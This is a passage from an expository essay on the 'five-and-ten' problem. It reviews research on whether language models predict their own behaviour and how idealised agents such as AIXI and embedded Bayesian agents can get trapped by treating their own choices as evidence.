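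Some models calculate expected payoffs in their written reasoning. They treat the similarity score *s* as the probability that the other player will make the same choice, and usually assume that the other player will defect if it doesn't. With the payoffs from the earlier twin example (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects), cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so the model should cooperate when *s* is above 50%. In a few cases, models assumed instead that a player who doesn't make the same choice makes the opposite one. Defecting is then worth *s* + 3(1−*s*), and the threshold rises to 75%.

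These texts list the options, predict an outcome for each and compare the results, so they appear to meet conditions 1, 2 and 4. They also use a link between the model's present choice and the outcome. However, the model doesn't first predict which option it will take itself; it works out what its copy would do under each option. GPT 5.4 mini doesn't need that prediction either, because it treats the other player as independent, and defecting then gives it a better outcome whatever the other player does. Causal decision theorists would recommend the same choice, so we can't count it as a spurious counterfactual.

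The calculations may also partly be justifications for choices the models had already made. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when the prompt stated that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, even though they had no number to calculate with. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were pure noise. Counting the justifications in written reasoning can't show that a model would have chosen differently without them.

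Garrabrant's twins, who get nothing if they take different bills, would make a better test than the prisoner's dilemma. The better choice depends on what the other twin does, so a model has to form some expectation about its copy, and therefore about itself. The stag hunt, another of the games that Kundu and colleagues used, is similar in that two players do best if both attempt the harder task, but a player who attempts it alone does badly. They found that information about similarity affected choices in that game mainly when similarity was low.

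Games in which players read each other's code would be even closer to the original problem, because a player facing a copy of its own program can use the code to predict its own move. In one of Kundu and colleagues' experiments, the models read each other's answers and reasoning, but not code, and tended to judge themselves highly similar to one another.

None of these studies tests the five-and-ten failure itself. Researchers could adapt the test suggested earlier for planners to a reasoning model, varying only the prompt's statement about the model's own likely choice. They would need many samples, because a failure that begins with an unlikely sentence might not appear in ten samples.

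## Language models that predict their own behaviour

The invented five-and-ten failure began when a model wrote that it was going to take the 5. Such a sentence could come from information the model has about its own behaviour. Several research groups have tested how well language models predict their own behaviour, and one has tested whether models act on these predictions.

### Predicting an answer by computing it

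In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about what they would do. For one question, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence, "Near the summits of Mount", and it had to predict the second letter of its continuation. For others, it had to predict whether it would answer with an even number, or whether it would pick the option that brings in more money. It had to reply without first writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the original prompt in a separate session and compared its response with its prediction.

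Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of prompts it had not trained on.

Another model might learn just as much from those examples, so the researchers also trained other models on them. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model overall, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%.

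In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training examples contained no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

The likely mechanism is *self-simulation*, in which the model computes its answer and then extracts a property of it. Some layers might arrive at "Fuji", and later layers might extract the "u". The prediction would then change whenever the behaviour changes, because the same computation produces both. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a single pass through the network can't write the story first. Binder and colleagues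 didn't look inside the models, so this remains a hypothesis.

A model that predicts its choice between the two bills this way has to evaluate them first, so the prediction can't have distorted the evaluation. A sound evaluation would produce the prediction "I'll take the 10", which does no harm if the model then reads it and deliberates again. A prediction based on a record of past choices doesn't require the model to evaluate the bills first, so it could distort the model's deliberation.

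### Self-knowledge or family resemblance

A model may predict its own behaviour better than another model does simply because the two models are different. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this with 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting point. The study measured which of two sentences each model found more probable, then asked the model which was better English. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

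The researchers found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting the next word. In the grammar test, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. However, these models had not been trained to predict their own behaviour, and the questions were not about choices. The GPT-4o result is also some evidence against the resemblance explanation, because after the model's behaviour was changed, its predictions matched the new version better than the old one, even though the two were very similar.

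In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. They asked four models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it.

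Untrained models also do poorly on questions about their own behaviour. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked models which words they would list as associations with a given word. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models expected far too many of the suggested words to appear in their lists. Most didn't appear, so always answering "no" would also have beaten random guessing. When models had to predict whether they would answer a request, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 32%. Most models' errors came from expecting to withhold an answer and then giving one. Reasoning models were no better than others at ranking questions by how hard they would find them.

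Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add the stricter requirement that a model must not only use its internal state but also represent that state as its own, as in "my answer was a guess". They accept that self-simulation gives a model access that outsiders lack. But self-simulation doesn't meet the stricter requirement, because a model can get from "Fuji" to its second letter, "u", without representing "Fuji" as something it would write.

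Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguishes introspection, which is access to one's current internal states, from *self-modelling*, which is knowing how one would respond in some situation. To test for introspection, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. When Singh and colleagues tried a similar test on four open models, the models often reported an injection when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. These models may detect that something is unusual without recognizing that it is inside them.

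Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the five-and-ten problem. Lindsey made a model's reply consist of an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. Adding the pattern after the reply did not have a similar effect. The model seems to use a trace of what it had been about to say. Such a trace carries information about a choice in progress, but here the model used it to judge a word already in the text.

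The five-and-ten failure can occur without introspection or accurate self-modelling. The proof-searching agent learned about its choice by reading its source code, which an outsider could also read. A language model could get the same kind of information from a log file or a developer's description of the model. The description could even be false when the model reads it and become true because the model acts on it.

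### Models that bet on their own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models act on predictions about themselves. In their main experiment, they offered a model nine contracts, one at a time, each to write a piece of Python code. The model could decline, or accept and earn $1 for correct code or lose $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and then its decision. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before estimating its chances.

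Half the contracts came from tasks that every model had solved and half from tasks that every model had failed, with small adjustments for two newer models. A model that accepted or declined every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that perfectly predicted which tasks it would solve would earn 50 cents per contract.

Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after repeated failures. GPT 4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Its stated confidence had fallen only a little, but it was averse to risk, so the small drop changed many of its decisions. It had not become any better at telling which tasks it could solve.

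To find out whether these decisions were rational given the estimates, Barkan and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold above which a model accepted and below which it declined. They allowed the threshold to vary with *w*, the model's winnings so far. At the threshold *p*, the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

Here *u* measures how much the model values a given amount of money. The threshold *p* is 1/2 if every dollar counts equally, and higher for a risk-averse model. Nearly all decisions fitted such thresholds, and the calculated values of *u* rose with winnings, as they should. The models lost money mainly because their estimates were too high.

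This is good evidence that the estimates and decisions are correlated, but weaker evidence that the estimates cause the decisions. A model that accepts nearly every contract would appear to follow a low threshold even if it ignored its estimates. The model also wrote the estimate and decision in the same reply, and an earlier leaning, like those that probes detect before a model reasons, could have produced both. Replacing "80%" with "30%" in the reply before the model writes its decision would directly test whether the estimate affects the decision.

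Experience did not always improve the estimates. In another experiment, ten models worked on software problems that allowed up to 70 tool calls, and estimated their chances of success after each call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, so current models may be better calibrated.

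### A contract that pays 10 or costs 5

Suppose a contract pays 10 dollars for success and costs 5 for failure, and declining it pays nothing. A model that cares only about average profit should accept if its chance of success *p* satisfies

$$10p-5(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\tfrac13$$

One model would succeed on 60% of contracts but predicts a 30% chance of success. By that estimate, accepting a contract would lose 50 cents on average, so the model declines, although accepting would earn it 4 dollars on average. Because it declines, it never sees a result that could correct its estimate. Another model would succeed only 20% of the time but predicts an 80% chance. It accepts because its estimate implies an average gain of 7 dollars per contract. It actually loses 2 dollars on average, but each attempt gives it evidence about its real success rate.

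The two errors take very different amounts of evidence to correct. Suppose each model treats its estimate as if it came from ten earlier attempts. The overconfident model starts with 8 successes out of 10 and needs about 35 real attempts to bring its estimate down to one third, at a cost of about 70 dollars. The underconfident model starts with 3 out of 10 and never makes an attempt, although a single success would raise its estimate to 4 out of 11, or 0.36, which is enough for it to begin accepting.

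The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found is expensive, but it protects models from this trap. The trap remains for individual tasks in their experiment, because a model that declined a contract did not learn whether it would have succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only half the contracts and could not perfectly separate the tasks it could do from those it could not, so it must have declined some that it could have fulfilled.

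The underconfident model's estimate is about itself, but it persists for the same reason as the stuck Q-learner's false estimate of 0. Neither error comes from predicting the current choice.

### Predicting success and predicting choice

"If I accept, I will probably succeed" and "I will probably accept" are different predictions. The decision whether to accept depends on the chance of success after accepting. A model can calculate its expected profit from accepting without estimating how likely it is to accept.

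A spurious counterfactual would arise if *q* distorted *p*. For example, a model might have a record of its past decisions on one kind of contract. It declined nearly all of them, accepted a few only because it had misread them, and succeeded in 20% of those it accepted. Now it reads a new contract correctly and would actually have a 60% chance of succeeding if it accepted. But it reasons that it normally declines such contracts, so if it accepted this one, it would probably have misread it and would have only a 20% chance. On that estimate it expects to lose 2 dollars, so it declines, which adds another refusal to its record.

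This model and the underconfident one both turn down good work. The underconfident model does so simply because it has a low estimate of its ability, whereas the model with the record has a low estimate because it expects to decline. A practice attempt at someone else's request might not correct the low estimate, since the model could still think that its own decision to accept would be a sign of misreading. Barkan and colleagues asked models how likely they were to succeed, but didn't test whether predicting the decision would affect that estimate.

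### Can a deliberator have odds on its own choice?

In these terms, philosophers disagree about whether an agent should have any value for *q* while it is still deciding. Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. Both theses would rule out certainty about taking the 5, but only the strong one would rule out the cosmic-ray agent's belief that it will *almost* certainly go left.

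Spohn and Levi defend the strong thesis with arguments about betting. Normally, someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance will pay up to half the prize for a bet on it. Spohn points out that this breaks down for bets on one's own choice. Suppose an agent choosing between the two bills can also buy a bet that it will take the 5. It should buy the bet and take the 5 if this leaves it with more than 10 dollars:

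| Price of the bet | Prize | Price as a share of the prize | Total from betting and taking the 5 | Buy the bet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 50% | 11 | Yes |
| 594 | 600 | 99% | 11 | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 50% | 9 | No |

The agent accepts one bet at 50% and rejects another at the same rate. Its decisions depend only on the net gain, so they don't reveal any probability of taking the 5.

Levi's argument starts with a bet on the option the agent prefers. An agent that prefers the 10 can make sure of winning a bet that it will take the 10, so it should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. If betting rates are probabilities, it must be certain that it will take the 10. It then no longer regards taking the 5 as possible, so it has only one option left and there is nothing for a theory of rational choice to compare.

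Rabinowicz replies that being willing to buy the bet *and* take the 10 doesn't imply being willing to buy the bet on its own. An agent with any doubt about what it will do wouldn't pay 100 dollars for a chance to win 100. Levi answers that we can consider the bet on its own only if the agent doesn't control the choice, in which case the agent isn't deliberating. Both arguments also assume a close link between beliefs and bets, which Rabinowicz thinks some people may reasonably reject.

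Hájek rejects these betting arguments, as well as the arguments from agency and from Levi's worry about having nothing to choose between. He also proposes several theoretical uses for assigning probabilities to one's own options. Vavova, commenting on his paper, describes the opposing view as a ban on taking predictions of one's own choices into account. This is narrower than a ban on having such predictions, and it is the restriction that matters for the five-and-ten problem.

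The two sides are close on that narrower point. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a defender of self-prediction who agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. This defender sees no need to rule out probabilities for one's own acts, as long as they play no part in calculating the expected value of any act. An agent that followed this rule would not make the mistake in the contract example, because *q* could not affect *p*. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* goes further, arguing that much of the dispute is about the meaning of words such as "belief" and "intention".

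### Asking for the prediction first

Levi allows an agent to predict its own choices when it isn't deliberating. On his view, a developer could ask a system in a separate session what it would choose, but the system should not use the answer in the session where it chooses. On Rabinowicz's and Hájek's view, the system could hold the prediction while it chooses and use it for other purposes, such as warning a user what it will probably do. It should still keep the prediction out of its estimates of what each option would yield.

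These views are about how a rational agent deliberates, and a trained model won't necessarily ignore a prediction that is already in its input. Binder et al. and Ezra et al. avoided this problem by testing predictions and behaviour in separate sessions. That design can measure how accurate the predictions are, but it can't show whether a prediction changes a choice.

It may also be unclear whether a model's statement about what it will do is a prediction or a decision. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) observes that both give us a view of our own future, but a prediction rests on evidence and a decision on reasons. In its example, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk without having decided to take it. When a model writes "I'll take the 5", it could be reporting what its record suggests or announcing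 a decision it has already made. Only a prediction would be evidence that might distort the model's view of the 10.

Researchers could compare models that choose without making a prediction, models that predict in a separate session, and models that predict and then choose in the same session. If only the last group chose differently, the effect would depend on having the prediction in the text. As in the test for planners, the prediction would also have to lower the model's estimate for the option it rejected.

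### The four conditions

The models in the contract experiment come close to meeting all four conditions:

| Condition | Models choosing whether to accept a contract |
|---|---|
| Options represented | Yes, accept and decline |
| Outcome predicted for each | Yes, a chance of success for accepting, and no gain or loss for declining |
| Self-prediction used in the predictions | Yes, but of later performance, not of the present choice |
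| Choice made by comparing predicted outcomes | Probably, though nobody has changed an estimate to see whether the decision follows |

This result is awkward for the sceptic because the models were trained policies with no search program around them, and even without hidden reasoning, their decisions fitted an expected-value comparison based on predictions about themselves. The sceptic's conclusion still holds only because those predictions were about the models' ability.

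Binder and colleagues' models can predict which option they would choose in a described situation. This brings them closer to deliberating over their own possible actions, but the predictions concern hypothetical choices, and the models didn't use them to make real ones. The closest test of such use was a task in which a model had to coordinate with copies of itself. Predicting its own choice should have helped, but training in self-prediction brought no clear improvement.

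## Agents designed to predict their own actions

The models that bid on contracts predicted their performance but not their choices. Some theoretical agents predict both. They use one model to forecast everything in their history, including their own actions, and judge an action by what the model predicts will follow it. That prediction can depend on why the agent would have taken the action, which is enough to reproduce the five-and-ten failure in an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

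### Mistaking one's own guess for knowledge

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the basic error with two boxes. One contains a prize worth +1 and the other a frog worth −1, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that include the expert's actions and their results, but not what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

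Now the model has to act. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it concludes

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid \text{opens 1})=\frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12}=1$$

The agent now predicts with certainty that it will get the prize, and it would have made the same prediction if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. In a conversation they imagine, a fast-food AI makes up the claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then uses its own statement as evidence.

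The mistake is to *condition* on the action, which means treating it as an ordinary piece of evidence. The alternative is to *intervene*, or set the action by fiat as search programs do, so that it reveals nothing about where the prize is:

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid do(\text{open 1}))=P(\text{prize in 1})=\tfrac12$$

An agent that intervenes can still learn from the results of its actions. Let θ be the hidden arrangement, *a* the action and *o* what the agent sees afterwards. The two ways of updating are

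$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The only difference is the factor *P*(*a*|θ), the chance that someone who knew θ would have taken this action. Ortega and colleagues compare the remedy to how the brain sends its sensory system a copy of each motor command, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

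A small simulation in *Shaking the foundations* shows how the error can affect later choices. A model of a noisy expert chose among several slot machines for 20 rounds without knowing which was best. In the three runs with conditioning, the model treated each of its own choices as evidence that an expert favored that machine. It settled mostly on a worse machine in two of these runs, and in one of those two it chose the same machine 19 times and won only five times. In all three runs with intervention, it tried several machines and ended up mostly on the best one.

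A similar error can occur in systems that condition on a high reward and take the action that usually preceded it. In the earlier forest example, where only hugging a teddy bear earns a reward of 1, an agent that conditions on that reward always goes to the forest, even though staying at home would earn more on average.

Conditioning is harmless when the model observes everything that influenced the expert's choice, because the choice then adds no information. Intervening requires knowledge of causes, which records of successful experts can't supply on their own. The records would look the same whether the experts knew where the prize was or opening a box somehow put it there, and in the second case the model would be right to predict a prize in whichever box it opened. Ortega and colleagues also show that a model learns to condition from factual signals, such as what the expert did, and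 to intervene from counterfactual signals, such as what the expert would have done in the situation the model has created.

With the two boxes, the delusion raises the model's estimates of both options equally, so it doesn't lead the model to favour the wrong one. A five-and-ten failure can only happen if taking one of the actions would be evidence of something bad about the agent.

### Am I normal or faulty?

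Consider an agent with two hypotheses about itself:

- With probability 0.99 it is normal. A normal agent takes the 5, and the 10 would pay 10 if it took it.
- With probability 0.01 it is faulty. A faulty agent grabs the 10 and tears it up, so the 10 pays 0.

The 5 pays 5 in either case. To evaluate the 10 by conditioning, the agent first works out what taking it would say about itself:

$$P(\text{faulty}\mid \text{takes 10})=\frac{0.01\times1}{0.99\times0+0.01\times1}=1$$

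So the agent expects to get 0 if it takes the 10. Taking the 5 would show that it is normal and would get it 5. It therefore takes the 5, which confirms its belief that it is an agent that takes the 5.

If it intervenes instead, the probabilities of the two hypotheses stay where they were, and the 10 is worth

$$0.99\times10+0.01\times0=9.9$$

This agent takes the 10.

The agent that conditions makes the same mistake as Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray agent. Here every number is defined, and the mistake doesn't depend on a theorem about provability. The agent meets all four conditions because it represents both bills, predicts a payoff for each, uses information about its present choice to make the predictions, and acts on the comparison. It knows that the 10 would pay 10 if the agent were normal, which it almost certainly is. But it uses that knowledge only in cases where a normal agent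 takes the 10, and it believes there are no such cases.

Suppose it thinks that a normal agent takes the 10 with a small probability ε. Conditioning now values the 10 at

$$10\times\frac{0.99\,\varepsilon}{0.99\,\varepsilon+0.01}$$

| Chance that a normal agent takes the 10 | Expected payoff of the 10, by conditioning | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 5 |
| 1% | 4.97 | 5 |
| 2% | 6.64 | 10 |
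| 10% | 9.08 | 10 |

The verdict changes at ε = 1/99 (about 1.01%), where an agent seen taking the 10 is as likely to be normal as faulty.

The agent's choice depends on the value of ε in its model of itself. Suppose the agent has spent 98 rounds under orders to take the 5 and then treats that record as evidence of its own habits. A common rule for small samples estimates the chance of an event that has not occurred in *n* trials as 1/(*n*+2), which here is 1%. With that estimate, the agent values the 10 at 4.97, so it keeps taking the 5 after the orders have lapsed. Each further round lowers ε and reduces the value the agent assigns to the 10.

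More data doesn't help if the data come from the agent's own behaviour. Suppose the fault has an independent 1% chance of occurring before each choice. Over 10,000 choices, the agent takes the 5 about 9,900 times and takes the 10 and tears it up about 100 times. "When I take the 10, I get 0" is then an accurate summary of its history, and a perfect statistical learner would reproduce it. The summary is a bad guide to choice because the tens paid nothing due to the fault, and taking the 10 doesn't cause the fault in a working agent.

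Testing itself for faults would help the agent, much as seeing what the expert saw would help Ortega and colleagues' model. If the test misses one fault in 1,000, an agent that passes needs an ε of only about 0.001% to prefer the 10. If the test is perfect, any positive ε is enough. But if the agent is certain that it is normal and that normal agents never take the 10, then when it considers taking the 10 it is conditioning on an event of probability zero, as in the original problem.

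### AIXI and Self-AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000), the best-known theory of an ideal learning agent, treats the agent as separate from the world it learns about. AIXI has unlimited computing power. It considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, updates the weights as it observes results, and plans for the highest expected reward. Each hypothesis about the environment takes the agent's actions as inputs and doesn't predict them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating the player.

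AIXI's choice of an action therefore isn't evidence about the environment. With the probabilities from the example, it would value the 10 at 9.9. It can still get stuck if its initial beliefs are bad enough. For example, if it starts out convinced that any departure from some routine leads to disaster, it keeps to the routine and never learns whether the belief is true. This belief is about the environment, and the agent didn't derive it from predicting its own choice.

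Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a model of the agent itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe how it keeps two separate sets of beliefs. One, written ξ, is about the environment, and only observations and rewards change it. The other, ζ, is about which policy the agent is running, and only actions change it. After a history *h*, the agent chooses

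$$\arg\max_a\,Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h,a)$$

which is the action with the highest expected reward if the agent behaves afterwards as ζ predicts. Planning one step ahead improves on the predicted behaviour, and ζ gradually learns to predict the improved behaviour, so the next step of planning starts from a better policy.

Self-AIXI also values the 10 at 9.9 in the normal-or-faulty problem, because its action changes only its beliefs about its policy. However, its predictions of its *later* actions can trap it. Recall the agent that chooses between a sure 6 dollars and a door leading to the 5 and the 10. Suppose Self-AIXI knows all the payoffs but gives itself a 90% chance of taking the 5 once inside. It values the door at

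$$0.9\times5+0.1\times10=5.5$$

and takes the 6. If it ever went through the door, it would compare the two bills and take the 10. Its prediction about itself is false, but the agent never goes where it could discover this. Unlike in the five-and-ten failure, the false prediction is about a later choice.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI under certain assumptions. One of these, that the agent's beliefs are *sensibly off-policy*, rules out this trap. In any situation, the agent's predicted behaviour may have a lower expected reward than the best it could achieve from there. The assumption requires that, on average, this shortfall is not much larger after an arbitrary action than after the actions the agent normally takes. In the example, the shortfall is 10 − 5.5 = 4.5 behind the door and 0 after the sure 6, so the assumption fails.

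Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition would hold for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, apart from some exotic ones. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this by showing that, for some ways of measuring program length, an agent that favours simple hypotheses can violate the condition and never come to act optimally by its own standards. They mention that Cole Wyeth had pointed to the same failure at about the same time, without a rigorous proof. Looking two steps ahead would get the agent through the door, but the theorem shows that an agent looking any fixed number of steps ahead can still fail. An agent whose planning horizon keeps growing avoids the problem.

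### One model for actions and observations

Wyeth and Hutter examine a more direct way of putting AIXI into its own world. Their *Joint AIXI* has a single set of hypotheses, each of which predicts the whole sequence of actions and observations. After a history *h* and an action *a*, it expects the observation *e* with probability

$$\xi(e\mid ha)=\frac{\xi(hae)}{\xi(ha)}$$

where ξ on the right is the probability that the combined hypotheses give to a sequence. Hypotheses that expected the action gain weight as soon as the agent considers taking it. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a form of evidential decision theory.

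In the normal-or-faulty problem, the probability of taking the 10 is 0.01, and the probability of taking it and receiving 10 dollars is 0. If Joint AIXI had only the hypotheses in this problem, it would therefore value the 10 at 0. The full Joint AIXI has infinitely many hypotheses and gives every finite history a positive probability, so it never divides zero by zero. But the value it assigns to an action it never takes still depends on the hypotheses in which it would take that action, and those hypotheses may be unrealistic in other ways.

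Wyeth and Hutter's theorems are about a different difficulty. Suppose an environment returns each action as the reward, 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. Some sequences of actions prevent Joint AIXI from ever reliably learning this rule. An adversary has to choose these actions, and no program could generate them. Nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the failure. This is a concern because Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can describe, so it cannot fully represent itself.

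Rescaling the model's probabilities so that they add up to 1, a standard adjustment, lets it learn any deterministic environment, however the agent chooses its actions. This doesn't settle the five-and-ten problem, because the theorem covers only the results of actions the agent takes. An agent that always takes the 5 would learn perfectly what the 5 pays, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would learn what the 10 pays.

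Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture of the same hypotheses that weights them only by how well they predicted past observations, given the actions. In the normal-or-faulty problem, the action being considered would then not change the weights, and the 10 would be worth 9.9 again. So whether an agent with a single model of actions and observations treats its choice as evidence depends on how it uses the model.

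### Beliefs about actions the agent never takes

Meulemans and colleagues deliberately condition on actions in their *embedded Bayesian agents*, which hold beliefs about whole universes that each include the agent. Their reasons are that conditioning allows new kinds of cooperation and that it matches current sequence models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions.

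They make two assumptions about these beliefs. A *grain of truth* means that the true universe, including the agent itself, is among the agent's hypotheses. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth about everything it will do and see. A *grain of uncertainty* means that every possible history has some positive probability, which keeps the conditional probabilities defined. A single hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy this second assumption. But if that were the only hypothesis in which the agent takes the 10, the agent would value the 10 at the average reward in random universes.

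As the agent learns its own habits, the probability of an action it never takes can shrink to zero. Meulemans and colleagues deal with this limit by a *conditional completion*. They take a series of models that each give the action a positive probability, let the models approach the agent's actual behaviour, and see what the conditional prediction approaches. The answer depends on the series. For an agent that always takes the 5, two possibilities are:

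| | Probability of taking the 5 and getting 5 | Probability of taking the 10 | What the 10 pays when taken | Limiting value of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare slips by a normal agent | 1 − ε | ε | 10 | 10 |
| Rare faults | 1 − ε | ε | 0 | 0 |

As ε goes to zero, both series describe an agent that takes the 5 and gets 5 every time, but they assign completely different outcomes to the action it doesn't take.

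A *subjective embedded equilibrium* is a set of policies and beliefs in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. With the second series in the table, always taking the 5 qualifies, even if taking the 10 would yield 10. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that in any environment where agents also have to learn the rewards of their actions, *any* set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs.

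The paper describes the danger in terms that fit the five-and-ten problem. An agent may believe that departing from its policy is strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. The paper calls this a "self-fulfilling trap", because the agent then never gathers the evidence that would correct its belief. It suggests that treating actions as evidence could make the ordinary problem of bad initial beliefs worse. The theorem doesn't show this, because the same result holds for agents that leave themselves out of their model of the world. The theorem also proves only that suitable beliefs exist, not that an agent with sensible initial beliefs would end up with them.

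For the normal-or-faulty problem, with only those two hypotheses, the four designs compare as follows:

| Agent | Is its present action evidence about the world? | Value of the 10 | What the theorems guarantee about untaken actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | 9.9 | No general protection from a bad initial belief |
| Self-AIXI | No, its beliefs about itself are separate | 9.9 | Eventual optimal planning, if its beliefs are sensibly off-policy |
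| Joint AIXI | Yes | 0 | Nothing |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | Yes | 0 | A defined prediction, but not a correct one |

Exploration is the obvious remedy. A Bayesian agent will sometimes try an action just to learn from it, but not if it expects a catastrophe. Thompson sampling forces more exploration by having the agent pick a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and act as if it were true. In the normal-or-faulty problem, the agent would pick "normal" 99% of the time and take the $10, since the $10 pays more on that hypothesis. It would then have $10, an outcome neither hypothesis allows, because normal agents don't take the $10 and faulty agents get nothing for taking it. The agent would need a third hypothesis about itself before it could learn from its success. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting such methods to embedded agents for future work, and warn that random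 exploration can disable an agent.

### Why anyone would want to condition

The case for conditioning rests on agents that resemble each other. In the twin prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. Suppose an agent believes that both will cooperate with probability 1−ε and both will defect with probability ε. When it conditions on its own action, it expects its twin to do the same, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. Its twin reasons the same way, and each gets 2. Nothing that happens contradicts their beliefs, so this is also a subjective embedded equilibrium.

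Meulemans and colleagues show how two identical agents could arrive there without knowing at the start that they are identical. The agents play repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round. Each gives an initial probability α to the other player being an exact copy of itself, and 1−α to the other player having an independently drawn policy. Let *m* be the probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in each of the first *k* rounds. If both players have defected in all *k* rounds, the probability that they are copies has risen to

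$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m}$$

because two independent policies are less likely than two copies to have matched this long. The agents start to cooperate when this exceeds one half.

For example, if α is 0.1 and *m* halves with each of the first few rounds, the probability of facing a copy is 0.47 after three rounds, when *m* is 1/8, and 0.64 after four. The agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. But if 30% of the randomly drawn policies defect forever, *m* never falls below 0.3, so the probability of facing a copy never exceeds 0.27 and the agents never cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two copies of one agent takes less code to describe than one with two different agents.

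Agents that intervene on their actions would defect throughout, which Meulemans and colleagues regard as a serious flaw. They see an intervention as a disturbance from outside, but an agent's deliberation as part of the universe it is trying to predict. Ortega and colleagues, however, recommend intervention for a model's own actions because conditioning on them produces delusions. Hutter is an author of both papers.

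The two recommendations are about different links between an action and the world:

| Problem | What links the action to the outcome | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize or frog | The expert knew where the prize was | Certain of the prize with either box | 1/2 for either box |
| Normal or faulty | A fault that is already present or absent | Takes the 5 | Takes the 10 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Both players run the same program | Cooperates and gets 2 | Defects and gets 1 |

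In the first two problems, the correlation stops holding when the agent deliberates. The model picking a box doesn't have the expert's knowledge, and a working agent that reasons its way to the 10 isn't choosing it because of a fault. In the third, the correlation still holds because the twin is going through the same deliberation. Conditioning works well in the twin problem and badly in the other two, but the agent uses the same formula in all three and has no separate test for whether a correlation will hold while it is choosing. Causal decision theorists would add that the twin's choice is also beyond the agent's control, and would recommend intervening in all three problems.

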